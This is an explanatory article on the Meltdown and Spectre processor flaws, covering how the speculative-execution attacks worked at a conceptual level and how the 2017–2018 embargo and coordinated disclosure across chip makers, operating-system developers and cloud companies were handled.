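# The Meltdown and Spectre embargo of 2017–2018 and what it shows about keeping secrets across an industry

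## The chip flaws and why so many companies had to fix them

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in the design of computer processors. They let a program read memory belonging to another program or the operating system, including any passwords, encryption keys and private documents stored there. Researchers told chip makers about the first of the flaws in June 2017, and the public learned of them in January 2018. In the seven months between, chip makers, operating-system makers and cloud companies, several of them direct competitors, prepared defences and said nothing in public. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told an October 2018 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Beyond Spectre*, that the weakness was "present in virtually every computer in use". No company could fix it alone, for reasons that start with how modern processors save time.

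### Guesses that leave traces

A processor calculates much faster than it can fetch data from main memory, where one fetch may take several hundred clock cycles. To avoid sitting idle, it uses a technique called speculative execution. When a program reaches an "if" whose answer depends on data still on its way from memory, the processor guesses which branch the program will take, saves a checkpoint and continues along that branch. If the guess is right, the processor keeps the results and has saved time; otherwise it returns to the checkpoint and discards the work. In a broader technique, out-of-order execution, the processor starts later instructions before it has finished earlier ones, and it can likewise discard the results of any that should not have run.

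Either way, the program ends up with the answer it would have reached one step at a time. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Spectre Attacks* that people had therefore assumed wrong guesses did not affect security.

The rollback is incomplete because the data the processor fetched while working ahead stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A program can't look into the cache directly, but it can time its own reads, and a read from the cache is much faster than a read from main memory. So an attacker can empty part of the cache, let the processor do some work that it will later discard, and then time a series of reads to find out which piece of data that work touched. Security researchers call this a side channel because information leaks through a by-product of the computation, in this case timing, rather than through its results.

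### One Meltdown read, step by step

Each running program has its own map of memory. Until 2018 the major operating systems also included their core, the kernel, in every program's map, which sped up the frequent switches between program and kernel. A permission setting barred ordinary programs from reading the kernel's part of the map. That part usually covered all or most of the machine's physical memory, including the memory of every other program, so this setting was all that kept a program from reading nearly everything in memory.

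*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed how an attacker could read protected kernel memory. For example, the attacker might want one byte, which happens to hold the number 84.

1. The attacker's program sets aside an array of 256 pages, one for each value that a byte can have, and makes sure that none of it is in the cache. It then asks for the forbidden byte. On a vulnerable chip the processor fetches the byte while it is still checking the permission, and raises the error only a moment later.
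2. In that moment the processor has already started on the program's next instructions, which multiply the byte by the size of a page and read the array at the resulting position. This brings part of page 84 into the cache. Then the error takes effect, and the processor discards the byte and everything calculated from it.
3. The program, which the attacker has written to survive the error, times a read from each of the 256 pages. Page 84 answers quickly and the rest answer slowly. The byte was 84.

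The number comes from a simplified trial in which the researchers planted the value themselves and then timed access to every page; only page 84 came back fast. In the real attack, the processor sometimes raises the error too soon and the program gets a zero, so it tries again. Repeating the three steps over many addresses copies out the machine's memory, at between 3.2 and 503 kilobytes a second according to Lipp and colleagues. In one demonstration, they recovered passwords stored in Firefox. The attack doesn't rely on any mistake in the operating system and needs little adjustment from one machine to the next.

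### How the two Spectre variants differ

In Meltdown, the attacker's own program reads memory it has no right to read. In Spectre, the attacker instead tricks the victim's code into reading something that code is allowed to read and leaving a trace of it in the cache. There are two ways to do this.

Variant 1 exploits a safety check. Programs routinely test whether a requested item lies within a list before they fetch it. The attacker sends valid requests until the processor predicts that the test will pass. The attacker then makes sure the list's length is not in the cache, which slows the test, and sends a request that points far beyond the end of the list. Without waiting for the result of the test, the processor reads the secret stored there and uses it as a position in a second array. The attacker recovers the secret with the same timing trick as in Meltdown. Kocher and colleagues wrote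 such an attack in JavaScript, the language of web pages, and read data from the memory of the browser running it.

Variant 2 exploits the way processors predict jumps. Some instructions send a program to an address that the processor must first look up, so the processor guesses the address from a table of recent destinations. The table identifies each jump by only part of its address. An attacker's program can therefore make jumps of its own that create false entries, which the processor then applies to the victim's jumps. This makes the processor speculatively run a fragment of code that the attacker has picked because it leaks data. Jann Horn (2018), a researcher in Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, ran this attack from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind that cloud companies rent out. After 10 to 30 minutes of preparation, the attack read the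 memory of the physical machine underneath at about 1,500 bytes a second.

Both variants require the attacker to study the victim's software, which makes Spectre harder to use than Meltdown. It is also harder to defend against. The public catalogue of security flaws gives each of the three variants its own CVE number:

| Variant | CVE number | Chips known to be affected in early 2018 |
|---|---|---|
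| 1, Spectre (bounds check bypass) | CVE-2017-5753 | Intel, AMD and Arm-based |
| 2, Spectre (branch target injection) | CVE-2017-5715 | Intel; Spectre in general also on AMD Ryzen and on Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips |
| 3, Meltdown (rogue data cache load) | CVE-2017-5754 | Most Intel chips, Samsung's Exynos M1 core, Arm's Cortex-A75; no AMD chips |

The entry for variant 2 is imprecise because Kocher and colleagues gave a single list of chips for Spectre as a whole. The evidence that AMD processors resist Meltdown is that Lipp and colleagues could not make the attack work on them and that AMD said its designs were immune. The simplified trial did work on AMD processors, however, so they also run ahead past an illegal read. The researchers supposed that AMD checks the permission earlier, but said nobody could be sure without the company's private documents.

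### What each layer had to change

That ignorance is one reason the work had to start with the chip makers. Horn sent them some ideas for defences but expected them to design the fixes, since they knew how their processors worked inside. They could also issue microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor. For variant 2, new microcode could give operating systems a way to restrict the guessing of jumps, but it could not remove the cause. Kocher told the National Academies workshop that speculative execution was working as designed and that the fault lay in the design. A maker would have to redesign the processor, test it, build it into new machines and wait for the old ones to go out of use. He thought the last vulnerable designs might not go out of production for up to 30 years. In 2017 the companies could prepare only mitigations, which make a flaw harder to exploit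 but leave its cause in place. Researchers have kept finding attacks of the same kind, and *Penetrating Shields* (2023) describes "a plethora" of them.

Even microcode usually reaches users through other companies. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Improving Hardware Component Vulnerability Disclosure*, chip makers have usually sent it to the companies that assemble computers, each of which has to test it against its own firmware. Chip makers have also sometimes sent it to operating-system makers or straight to cloud companies.

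The job of fixing Meltdown fell mainly to operating system developers. Researchers at Graz University of Technology had already written KAISER, a patch that removes nearly all of the kernel from each program's memory map. They had meant it to stop attackers from locating the kernel in memory, but it also blocked Meltdown, because a program cannot fetch what is not on its map. Linux developers turned it into kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), and Microsoft and Apple each built their own version. *Notes from the Intelpocalypse* (Corbet, 2018) put the slowdown from KPTI at 5 to 30 per cent.

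KPTI does not protect against Spectre. For variant 1, programmers had to find every check in the kernel that an attacker might abuse and put a barrier after it, and Corbet expected them to keep adding new vulnerable checks. For variant 2, systems without the microcode needed a defence that replaces each vulnerable jump with a short detour that stops the processor from guessing. Compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine instructions, had to produce these detours. On 4 January 2018, the day after the flaws became public, the necessary changes to the GCC compiler had not yet arrived, and the main Linux kernel contained no defence against either Spectre variant. Because any web page can run JavaScript on a visitor's machine, browser makers also had to issue updates that made the attack harder to carry out from a page.

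Hypervisors, the programs that run several virtual machines on one physical computer, needed fixes just as operating systems did. Horn's variant 2 attack broke the isolation they are meant to provide, so their makers needed new software as well as the chip makers' microcode. Cloud operators then had to install all of this on machines shared by customers who had no reason to trust one another. Some cheaper hosting firms were worse off because they separated customers only by containers, which share one kernel. Meltdown exposed each customer's data to all the others on the same machine. Lipp and colleagues wrote that these firms could switch to full virtual machines or use KAISER, and expected either to raise costs considerably.

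Some fixes also depended on others. The variant 2 defence described in CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) needed an operating-system update that was no use until the chip maker had written the microcode and someone had delivered it. CERT/CC, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws between finders and makers, eventually listed 46 companies and projects for the three variants and marked 36 of them as affected.

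### Embargoes and coordinated disclosure

When security researchers find a flaw, they normally first tell those who can fix it, then tell the public once the fixes are ready. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, or CVD. It usually relies on an embargo, an agreement among those who know of the flaw to say nothing about it in public until a set date. The reasoning is that announcing a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers more than it helps users, who can do little about it.

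Usually, someone finds a flaw in one company's product and reports it to that company, which spends a few months on a patch before the two publish together. Only the company has to act, and it has the knowledge and means to fix the flaw. A flaw in a widely used component is somewhat harder to handle. Heartbleed, found in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, affected a great many products, but OpenSSL's developers could write a single correction, which everyone who built the library into their own products could then adopt.

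Meltdown and Spectre called for multi-party disclosure, in which several organisations must each act before users are protected. Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, described two forms of this in evidence to a US Senate committee. In one, many makers must each write their own fix, and in the other, one maker writes a fix that others must wait for and pass on. The chip flaws involved both. Intel, AMD, Arm, Microsoft, Apple and the Linux developers had separate designs to protect, while computer makers and Linux distributors depended on fixes from the developers who write the components. A company that finished early would want to publish at once, but doing so would show attackers where to look in the products of every company that had not finished.

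In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) called disclosure between one researcher and one vendor "largely a solved problem" but said multi-party disclosure "remains unsolved". His organization, CERT/CC, works mostly on multi-party cases and so has some interest in calling them hard, but Kocher, one of Spectre's finders, also described its handling as "a big, complicated mess". The nature of the flaws made coordination harder. A maker working on an ordinary flaw can hold the embargo until the repair is done. Here the repair was years away, so the companies had to agree on how much mitigation, by how many of them, was enough to justify disclosure.

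On 1 June 2017 Project Zero reported the two Spectre variants to Intel, AMD and Arm. It reported Meltdown separately, before 28 July. The flaws became public on 3 January 2018. Manion says the secret leaked six days early, so the agreed publication date was 9 January. *When Performance Is Pursued Above All*, in Communications of the ACM, is consistent with this date, placing a press story of 2 January a week before the planned announcement.

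## The embargo as an agreement: its owner, its deadline and its rules on talking

"The embargo" is the industry's name for several separate arrangements behind the planned disclosure date of 9 January 2018. Project Zero gave the chip makers a deadline. Intel told its customers about the flaws only after they had agreed to keep them confidential. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux kernel, signs no such agreements and gives Intel only his word. The arrangements bound different people, and a different party could call off each one.

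### How 90 days became 222

Project Zero's standard rule is to report a flaw to the product's maker, allow 90 days for a fix, and then publish. If the maker finishes sooner, the two publish sooner. In the Google Cloud Platform Podcast episode *CPU Vulnerability Security with Matt Linton and Paul Turner*, Linton, who manages security incidents at Google, called the rule a compromise between publishing a flaw at once, before anyone can defend against it, and leaving publication entirely to the maker.

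The 90 days, counted from the first report on 1 June 2017, ran out on 30 August. Project Zero reported Meltdown later, but even a separate count for Meltdown would have ended in October. According to Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a US House committee that the deadline moved twice. The second move took it to 9 January 2018, 222 days after the first report. Intel (2018) wrote in its own letter to the committee that Project Zero had settled on that date after consulting the companies preparing defences.

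SecurityWeek reported that those companies attributed the extension to the complexity of the flaws and their mitigations. Paul Turner, a Google engineer who worked on the defences, said in the podcast that the fixes had to pass through a chain of suppliers and could not have reached the users at the end of it within 90 days.

The companies could ask for more time, but only Project Zero could grant it or take it back. Linton said the team kept asking whether secrecy was still better for users. Just before the planned date, outsiders began putting together public examples of the flaw and of ways to attack it. He thought secrecy then did more harm than good, and Project Zero published on 3 January. iTnews' *Critical chip flaw affects Intel, AMD and ARM* reported this as Project Zero breaking an agreed embargo. That is fair if the date was a mutual promise, but if it was a finder's deadline,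 Project Zero could bring it forward much as it had put it back.

### What the chip makers owned

At the Black Hat security conference in 2018, Linton said that the chip makers "owned the embargo". He meant that, under the usual rules of disclosure, they decided whom to tell, according to TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018). Alphabet also let them decide whether to inform governments.

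The companies' letters to Congress seem to contradict him, since they wrote that Project Zero had set the embargo, but the two accounts are compatible. Project Zero controlled the date and could give the work more time, but by its own practice it left the chip makers to decide who should join. Each side had a reason to place the responsibility elsewhere, because the committee was asking why so few people had known. Linton thought the makers had picked the right parties "for the most part", although he had pressed them to add others. Christopher Robinson, who led product security at the Linux company Red Hat, had also pressed them to add more.

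It makes sense for the maker of a faulty product to keep the list, because it knows how the product works and who builds on it. Intel pointed out that it sells components rather than finished computers, so it needs its customers to get updates to users. But in this case the list had three owners. Robinson told the same panel that chip manufacturers seldom talk to one another and "don't like to share information". If each kept its own list, nobody could notice a name missing from all three.

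The owner also does not have to be the company whose product is at fault. Lutomirski (2018), in *Handling of embargoed security issues*, a mailing-list discussion among Linux kernel developers, recalled another flaw in Intel and AMD processors that had attracted much less press. Microsoft did all the coordinating, "remarkably well" in his view once the process got going. He gave no details, and Linux was barely affected, so the case is a weak precedent.

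### Who can end a promise, and what breaking it costs

Intel's agreements with its customers were more conventional than Project Zero's deadline. Intel gave computer makers and cloud companies what they needed to install the defences, and in return they promised to keep it confidential until 9 January. Customers could not shorten that period. Intel could presumably have released them early, but it had taken the date from a deadline it did not control. When Project Zero published on 3 January, the customers' promise still had six days to run, although the flaws were now public.

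In principle, breaking a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) means a lawsuit. Theodore Ts'o, a kernel developer, once signed one in his own name so that he could discuss drafts of a firmware standard, and he described this as putting his house on the line. He was writing in a discussion about how to handle embargoes after Meltdown, which Kosina (2018), a developer at the Linux company SUSE, had opened in September 2018. David Woodhouse replied that nobody would really lose a house, and that the practical penalty was that the company would leave you out next time. He wrote that somebody had in fact broken the Meltdown and Spectre embargo, and that as far as he knew nothing had followed except "a bit of tutting".

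Lutomirski went further, arguing that if Meltdown had leaked in September 2017, suing would have done nothing for Intel, and newspapers would have reported that the company was taking people to court instead of fixing its chips. These views come from people who dislike NDAs, and Woodhouse claimed to know only what he had heard. But the argument is strong, because damages cannot restore secrecy, and a company in a security crisis has little to gain from a public fight with the engineers who are repairing its product.

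Torvalds promises informally to keep such secrets and does not sign NDAs. He began refusing them when he worked for a direct competitor of Intel and could not sign one covering an old flaw that locked up Intel processors. This turned out to suit him, because when such secrets leaked, he did not have to work out which of the things he knew were still legally covered. He wrote that companies have learned over the years that the leaks do not come from him, and that Intel knows he has signed nothing and accepts it.

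Anyone can break an informal promise by talking. Thomas Gleixner, another senior kernel developer, still thought the penalty was high, because the person would lose the trust of the whole developer community and their place in that embargo. If Woodhouse was right about NDAs, the penalty for breaking one is much the same in practice. Informal promises and NDAs differ more in who can be let in and how quickly.

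### Hub and spoke

An embargo also needs a rule about who may talk to whom. Usually the arrangement is hub-and-spoke, in which one party deals with each of the others separately. The others do not speak to one another and might not know who else has been told. The alternative is a shared bus, in which everyone who knows of the flaw can talk to everyone else. It is named after the set of wires that several components share in a computer.

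Tyzenhaus (2018), in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of slides from CERT/CC, wrote of the first arrangement that "Hub & Spoke does not scale". She asked whom the party in the middle should notify and whom it had missed. In her version of the shared bus, the makers share files and talk to one another in a private online space, and a maker who joins late can read everything that went before. A coordinator still sets the dates and decides whom to invite.

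Tyzenhaus also quoted Microsoft's letter to Congress. Microsoft wrote that hub-and-spoke suits simpler cases, but a case like Meltdown and Spectre can require a shared bus, with conference calls, group meetings and private mailing lists. According to Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, the companies did not move beyond hub-and-spoke until November 2017, five months into the embargo.

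Google was the first to suffer from the hub-and-spoke arrangement. Project Zero had not told the rest of the company about the flaws, and TechTarget reports that the researchers pointed this out to the chip makers. The chip makers nonetheless assumed that Horn had informed the right people at Google. Linton's team, which had to organise the company's response, heard only in mid-July, 45 days after the first report. Google ran a very large cloud business and would go on to develop one of the main defences, but it had lost half of the original 90 days. Project Zero's silence also contributed to the delay. Turner said Google had not wanted a head start over the rest of the industry, but this left Project Zero depending on others to tell its own employer. Asking Google's security team would have exposed the mistake, but under this arrangement nobody seems to have done so.

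Web browsers came into the work only in late October, when Microsoft told the others that it had built a working attack on them. It is hard to say how much of this delay came from the rules on talking, since perhaps nobody in the circle had thought of attacking a browser until then. Horn explains that variant 1 needs either vulnerable code already present in the victim or a built-in engine that will produce such code on request. He attacked the Linux kernel through such an engine, eBPF, which runs small programs that ordinary users supply. A browser's JavaScript engine also turns strangers' programs into machine instructions. A browser engineer who had seen Horn's reasoning in June might well have realized that browsers could be attacked in the same way, but the browser makers were not yet included.

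### Linux, cut off from itself

The arrangement suited Linux worst because no single company develops it. Thousands of people, many employed by different firms, write the kernel "upstream". Distributions such as Red Hat, SUSE and Debian then adapt it and deliver it to users. The two groups normally coordinate on public mailing lists, where anyone can review a patch.

Lutomirski estimated that fewer than five upstream developers outside Intel had heard of the flaws in good time. Those few had no way to reach the people working on the same problem for the distributions. He did not think the kernel's own procedures were at fault, writing that the developers "weren't allowed to have a sane process". Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, which receive only fixes, gave a similar account in slides from October 2018. He wrote that the chip makers had told companies rather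 than the developers responsible for the affected code, and that the developers heard so late that their fixes were late too.

He put this down to habit, since businesses are used to dealing with other businesses. But one major cloud company had told him that fewer than a tenth of its Linux machines ran a version with commercial support. The rest ran kernels straight from the developers or from volunteer distributions such as Debian, so a chip maker that called only its corporate contacts would miss the people who maintained those kernels.

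The release dates give some idea of the result. For Intel-type processors, Kroah-Hartman lists the first stable kernel with the Meltdown defence on 2 January 2018, but the first fix for variant 1 on 17 January and for variant 2 not until 11 March. The distributions had also moved the Meltdown patches into their older kernels so differently that speed test results varied widely between them. One would expect such differences from teams that had to solve the same problem without talking to each other, though Kroah-Hartman does not give this as the reason.

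Isolation cannot explain all of the delay. Fixing variant 2 took new compilers as well as a new kernel, and would have been slow under any rules. In the summer of 2018, Intel told kernel developers fairly early about another speculative execution leak, Foreshadow (also known as L1TF), and let everyone involved talk to one another. Stable kernels with the fixes came out one day after that embargo lifted, but they still needed several hurried corrections because embargoed code gets little testing.

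### The November meeting

In early November 2017 the chip makers, the researchers and a small group of affected companies, including Google and Microsoft, met in person. Doerr told the Black Hat panel that such meetings are rare, for legal and competitive reasons, and that collaboration rose by "an order of magnitude" afterwards. Linton agreed, saying that until then "we were all afraid to talk to one another."

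Doerr singled out Turner, who had explained Retpoline, his defence against variant 2, to Microsoft and other companies. Retpoline, the detour described earlier, slows programs down less than the microcode alternative, but it protects only software that has been rebuilt to use it.

Google lost little by giving this to a competitor. A cloud company gains something from having a faster fix than its rivals, but it also depends on their products. Linton, speaking from an Apple laptop, said in the podcast that he could not keep Google secure if Apple was not secure. The companies had had this interest in each other's security since June, but before November they lacked permission and an occasion to act on it, and perhaps did not know who else was part of the embargo.

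The meeting came more than two months after Project Zero's original deadline of 30 August. If the team had kept to that date, it would have published before the browser makers had started work and before Microsoft had seen Retpoline. This supports the decision to extend, but it also means that part of the extra time made up for months in which people who already knew the secret were not talking to each other.

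The new openness did not reach everyone either. Red Hat's team officially heard only at the end of November. Corbet's account of 4 January shows that the main Linux kernel still had no defence against either Spectre variant, two months after Google had explained a defence to Microsoft.

### Did silence inside the circle protect the secret?

Doerr's warning that every person added makes a leak more likely is a reason to tell fewer people. The case for keeping the parties apart usually starts from the same warning, but letting people who already know talk to each other doesn't increase the number who know.

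A better argument for keeping groups apart is that people who know only one piece can give away only that piece. Intel told its customers no more than they needed to install the defences. A computer maker that received new microcode to test, without an explanation, could reveal that a fix was coming but not how to mount the attack. Withholding the details makes sense for those who only pass fixes on, but it does not work for the engineers who design them, because they have to understand an attack to defend against it. By November, Google's and Microsoft's engineers already knew enough to attack a hypervisor or a browser, and keeping the two groups apart could not reduce what either knew.

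Later events give little support for keeping the engineers apart. The companies talked more freely from early November, and the secret held for about two more months, even though Doerr put the number of people working on it across the industry in the thousands. According to the Google Cloud Platform Podcast's interview with Turner, outsiders began asking questions because matching fixes appeared in Linux, Windows and Apple's systems. Separating the engineers would not have hidden those fixes. This evidence is weak, because the visible patches and the freer talk came in the same weeks, and a leak by word of mouth would have been hard to distinguish from a good guess.

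The embargoes of mid-2018 support the same conclusion. For Foreshadow, the developers worked together on an encrypted mailing list they had set up, and neither Gleixner nor Kroah-Hartman reports an early leak. A smaller flaw that June did become public early. Kroah-Hartman attributed that to developers at OpenBSD and FreeBSD, two other free operating systems, who had worked it out for themselves without being told.

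Keeping the informed parties apart can even put a secret at risk. An engineer who needs help and does not know who else has been told must either stay stuck or guess, and guessing wrong reveals the secret to an outsider. Linton advised the Black Hat audience to tell each party which others had been informed. This takes the owner of an embargo almost no effort, and it would have closed Google's 45-day gap on the first day.

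### The quarrel over NDAs

In the discussion of September 2018, several kernel developers objected to working under NDAs. Kroah-Hartman said that some of them could not legally sign. James Bottomley, another kernel developer, countered that a lawyer could draft an acceptable NDA for anyone with a leading role in an open-source project, so refusing one was a choice. Torvalds refuses NDAs as a policy, which supports Bottomley's argument.

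The objection about time is much harder to answer. Ts'o's personal NDA took months to arrange because lawyers on both sides had to approve it, and the Linux Foundation, the industry body that supports the kernel, could not take on the risk for developers who worked elsewhere. Mauro Carvalho Chehab expected to spend weeks explaining open source to his employer's lawyers, and some countries' lawyers want the contract in the national language. An embargo is too short for such delays, since developers often find out whom they need only halfway through the work. Gleixner (2018) wrote that even during the better-run embargoes of 2018, it took almost two months to bring in Kroah-Hartman. The experts on BPF, the part of the kernel that Horn had used for his attack, could not be consulted in time.

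The NDAs also created a problem for developers who had signed them. Each was typically between an employer and the chip maker, and did not say whether the developer could talk to someone at another firm. Lutomirski, whose NDA came through his company, asked for "the opposite of an NDA", a written statement that the people working on a flaw may discuss it among themselves, whatever they have signed before, and may publish their patches on the day the embargo ends. The statement would also set an end date and let the developers refuse an extension, which only Project Zero could do in 2017.

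The companies had reasons too. Intel told Congress that informing more firms would not have produced fixes any faster and would have made an early leak more likely. Chehab, who had not worked on the flaws himself, assumed that a company with a faulty product wants to limit who knows and to have some legal protection if the details get out. Dave Hansen, an Intel engineer, thought companies want to feel in control of the information and do not care much about the NDA itself. He thought they use one because that is how they normally deal with other companies. If he is right, something else that gave them the same feeling of control could replace the NDA.

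Bottomley wondered whether the kernel developers would have fared better with an NDA framework. Kosina replied that they had eventually worked under NDAs, which was how the fixes had reached the distributions by the release date. He said the failures were in timing, the sharing of information and the channels back to the chip makers. Bottomley answered that, as he understood it, the NDAs had come late. He had the impression that the lawyers involved had found no contract covering the kernel developers and had shut most of them out. If the lawyers had had a standard agreement to offer, the developers might have joined much earlier. That might well have solved the timing problem, but it would have done little for the other two unless the agreement also allowed people to talk.

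Torvalds preferred to bargain. He wrote that a flaw in a chip is the chip maker's problem, and that if a company made it too hard to help, he would tell journalists it had obstructed the repair. He could make that threat because Intel needs Linux to run well on its processors, and a small project with nothing to withhold lacks that leverage.

Gleixner proposed an arrangement more familiar to companies. The kernel project would appoint a few coordinators whom the industry trusted, and they would work under a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intentions without an NDA's legal force. They could bring in any developer whose expertise they needed, on trust. Hansen's experience suggested that chip makers might accept this, since the people who control embargoes respect a written process more than one engineer's opinion. The kernel developers later adopted their own written rules.

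## The need to know: which makers were told, and when

Everyone in the embargo agreed that only people who needed to know should hear of the flaws before the public, but they disagreed about who needed to know. A chip maker could tell only the engineers who would write the fixes, or also the companies that would have to install them, or anyone whose customers would be exposed on the day of publication. Depending on this choice, a company or project had seven months to prepare, a few weeks, or no time at all.

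### Four rules for choosing

TechTarget reported that Robinson, of Red Hat, gave the simplest rule at the Black Hat panel, which was that anyone who can "add value" should be let in to help. By value he seems to have meant help with the fixes. He had pushed for the chip makers to bring in other commercial Linux companies, which compete with Red Hat, because they had helped to develop the defences. He also said that an owner can tell different people different amounts, since not everyone needs the full details.

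Linton said that Google tries to use "objective criteria". For these flaws it wanted to include chip designers, the people who maintain operating systems and virtualization software, and developers whose kernel drivers involved speculation. With a list of roles, nobody has to judge how useful or trustworthy a particular firm is, and a project's size does not matter. But someone must first work out which roles a flaw affects. Linton's list, at least as TechTarget reported it, did not include browser makers or compiler developers, though the defences needed both.

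Intel wrote to the House committee that before the leak it had told only "companies who could assist Intel in enhancing the security of technology users". This is similar to Robinson's rule but narrower, because he would admit anyone who could help, not just companies that could help Intel. A volunteer project that repairs its own operating system makes some technology users safer, but Intel would decide whether that counts as assisting Intel.

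Manion described a broader, three-tier scheme to the Senate. An owner would first tell the makers of the original component, here Intel, AMD and Arm, and then the makers whose products build on it, here Microsoft, Google and Apple. In rare cases it would also tell major service providers, such as the large cloud companies, and organisations that keep the internet and other critical infrastructure running. Members of this last tier might write no fixes, but Manion wanted them ready because they install updates for large numbers of people and because everyone else downloads patches over the networks they run.

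Intel and Manion differ most over this last tier. The committee had asked whether Intel had considered the embargo's effect on sectors such as healthcare and energy. Intel replied, as it had about other firms, that telling the people who maintain equipment in those sectors would raise the risk of a leak without speeding up the fixes. That is a good answer if the purpose of notice is to get fixes written. Manion was worried about the effect of surprise, because many organisations first heard of the flaws on 3 January and put considerable effort into understanding them, which he thought drew attention away from security problems that may have been more pressing.

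Intel's conduct gives Manion some support. It told computer makers and cloud companies about the mitigations so that they could test and install them, though it did not need these companies to invent anything. Intel therefore accepted that its direct customers needed to know in order to prepare, but it did not apply this reasoning to the people those customers served.

### From June to January

The three chip makers heard on the same day. Arm's decisions about whom to tell next are the easiest to follow because Joyce Kim, its chief marketing officer, explained them to the Senate (*Testimony of Joyce Kim*, 2018). Arm licenses designs and does not sell chips. Some licensees, its "architecture partners", design their own processors to Arm's specification, so Arm could not know whether those processors were vulnerable. It told these partners within ten days. Its "implementation partners" manufacture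 processors that Arm designed in full. Arm knew these partners would be affected and that it would supply their mitigations itself, so it did not tell them until January 2018. Kim did not say whether this was before or after the flaws became public.

Intel wrote that a core group of companies had worked on the mitigations first, and that it had later included some of its customers.

AppleInsider's *Congress questions Apple, others over decision to keep Meltdown and Spectre details* reported that, according to the House committee that questioned the companies, Project Zero told a handful of large firms, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, in June 2017. Liam Tung's *Meltdown-Spectre* says more cautiously that "at least parts of each company" had known since June. That caution seems right, because Google was also among these companies and the team that would run its response did not hear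 until mid-July. A June date for Apple or Amazon might mean only that a few engineers knew.

It is also unclear who told them, since Project Zero's practice was to let the chip makers decide whom to tell. In February 2018 the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) wrote that the full picture of who had known and whom they had told was "far from clear". It asked the companies to name every outside body they had told before publication.

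Linux kernel developers were told during the autumn, partly through the efforts of Kees Cook, who works on kernel security at Google and was one of the few among them who already knew. Cook described this at a January 2018 panel, reported in *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018). Even inside Google, he had to be careful whom he spoke to, and anyone he wanted to tell had to go through a "somewhat difficult" approval process. He tried to have the kernel's maintainers, above all those responsible for Intel-type processors, informed by the time of a developers' meeting in late October. Once they knew, the work appeared to speed up.

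Computer makers found out even later. According to a confidential Intel document about variant 2, described in SearchSecurity's *Intel Spectre vulnerability memo raises questions of OEM disclosures* (2018), Intel first told them on 29 November 2017, under an NDA. That was 181 days after Intel learned of the flaw, and almost four months after Project Zero first granted extra time, on 7 August. Intel did not answer the publication's questions about the delay. It later told Congress that it had approached customers once the mitigations were "sufficiently developed".

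The first batch of microcode reached outside companies on 24 December, 16 days before the planned announcement. Some of those updates made machines restart unexpectedly, and Intel withdrew them in January. Customers could not easily coordinate with each other while they waited. According to a press report copied to the Cryptography mailing list under the title *INTC*, the memo included a request that anyone proposing to coordinate with other parties write to Intel and encrypt the sensitive details.

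FreeBSD, one of the BSD family of free operating systems descended from a version of Unix written at Berkeley, was the last group known to have heard before publication. Benno Rice, a member of its core team, told the January panel that the news had arrived roughly eleven days before the embargo broke, around Christmas. The project's security team gave a matching account on 8 January in Tetlow's *Response to Meltdown and Spectre* (2018). It said it had been briefed under an NDA in late December, with publication set for 9 January, and that its fixes would be late because it had been told late.

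| Who heard | When | Notice before 3 January 2018 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 | About seven months | SearchSecurity |
| Arm's architecture partners | Within ten days of that | Nearly seven months | Kim |
| Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, or parts of them | June 2017, by the House committee's account | Six to seven months | Tung |
| Google's incident response team | Mid-July | Five and a half months | TechTarget |
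| Linux kernel maintainers | Around late October | About ten weeks | Edge |
| Red Hat | End of November | About five weeks | TechTarget |
| Computer makers, for variant 2 | 29 November | Five weeks | SearchSecurity |
| Several antivirus makers, from Microsoft | Before publication | Some weeks | Wccftech |
| FreeBSD | Late December | About eleven days | Edge |
| Arm's implementation partners | January 2018 | Two days at most | Kim |

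How early a maker was told depended only loosely on whether it could write a fix. Red Hat, which was writing fixes, was told in the same week as the computer makers, which were testing them. Microsoft needed the antivirus makers because its changes to Windows to defend against Meltdown stopped some of their products from working. It told several of them, but Tung reported that many others were unprepared when the updates came out.

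### Those who learned from the news

OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, said the project received no advance notice. He told the Australian site iTWire, which Slashdot quoted in *OpenBSD's De Raadt Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclosure of Intel CPU Bug*, that only "Tier-1 companies" had received advance information. He called this "selective disclosure" and said that everyone below that level had suffered for it. FreeBSD, which was briefed late, is a small exception to his claim that only Tier-1 companies were told.

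Justin Sherrill reported on a New York BSD user group's mailing list, in *Intel vulnerability discussion* (2018), that DragonFly BSD, a smaller relative, had received no notice either. He was answering George Rosamond, who believed that OpenBSD had received none and did not know whether NetBSD, another member of the family, had been told.

Katie McLaughlin said on the January panel that Divio, her employer and a cloud company that hosts websites, had learned of the flaws only when the embargo broke. Jessie Frazelle, a Microsoft engineer on the same panel, thought small cloud providers in general had received no notice.

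How much DigitalOcean knew is less clear. Tung quoted its message to customers on 3 January, which blamed "the strict embargo placed by Intel" for limiting its understanding of the possible impact. The company may have heard nothing, or it may have known a little and been unable to learn more. CERT/CC, which might have noticed which companies had not been told, also first heard on 3 January.

### A project that can fix only itself

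The BSD projects are a hard case for all four rules. Each maintains an operating system that runs on Intel chips, and nobody else will repair it. Linton's list of roles would include them, and Manion's scheme puts them in the same tier as Microsoft and Apple. They also meet Robinson's test if value to their own users counts. But a volunteer project is not a customer in the way a computer maker is, and it may have no contact at the chip maker.

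Sherrill argued that giving notice would have been almost no burden on the companies. He accepted that BSD systems might be only 1 per cent of the market, but said the flaws affected "almost 100% of BSD users". If companies decide whom to tell by counting users, they will always put small projects last, because telling Microsoft protects far more people. But a Windows update doesn't help someone running DragonFly, who benefits only if someone tells DragonFly.

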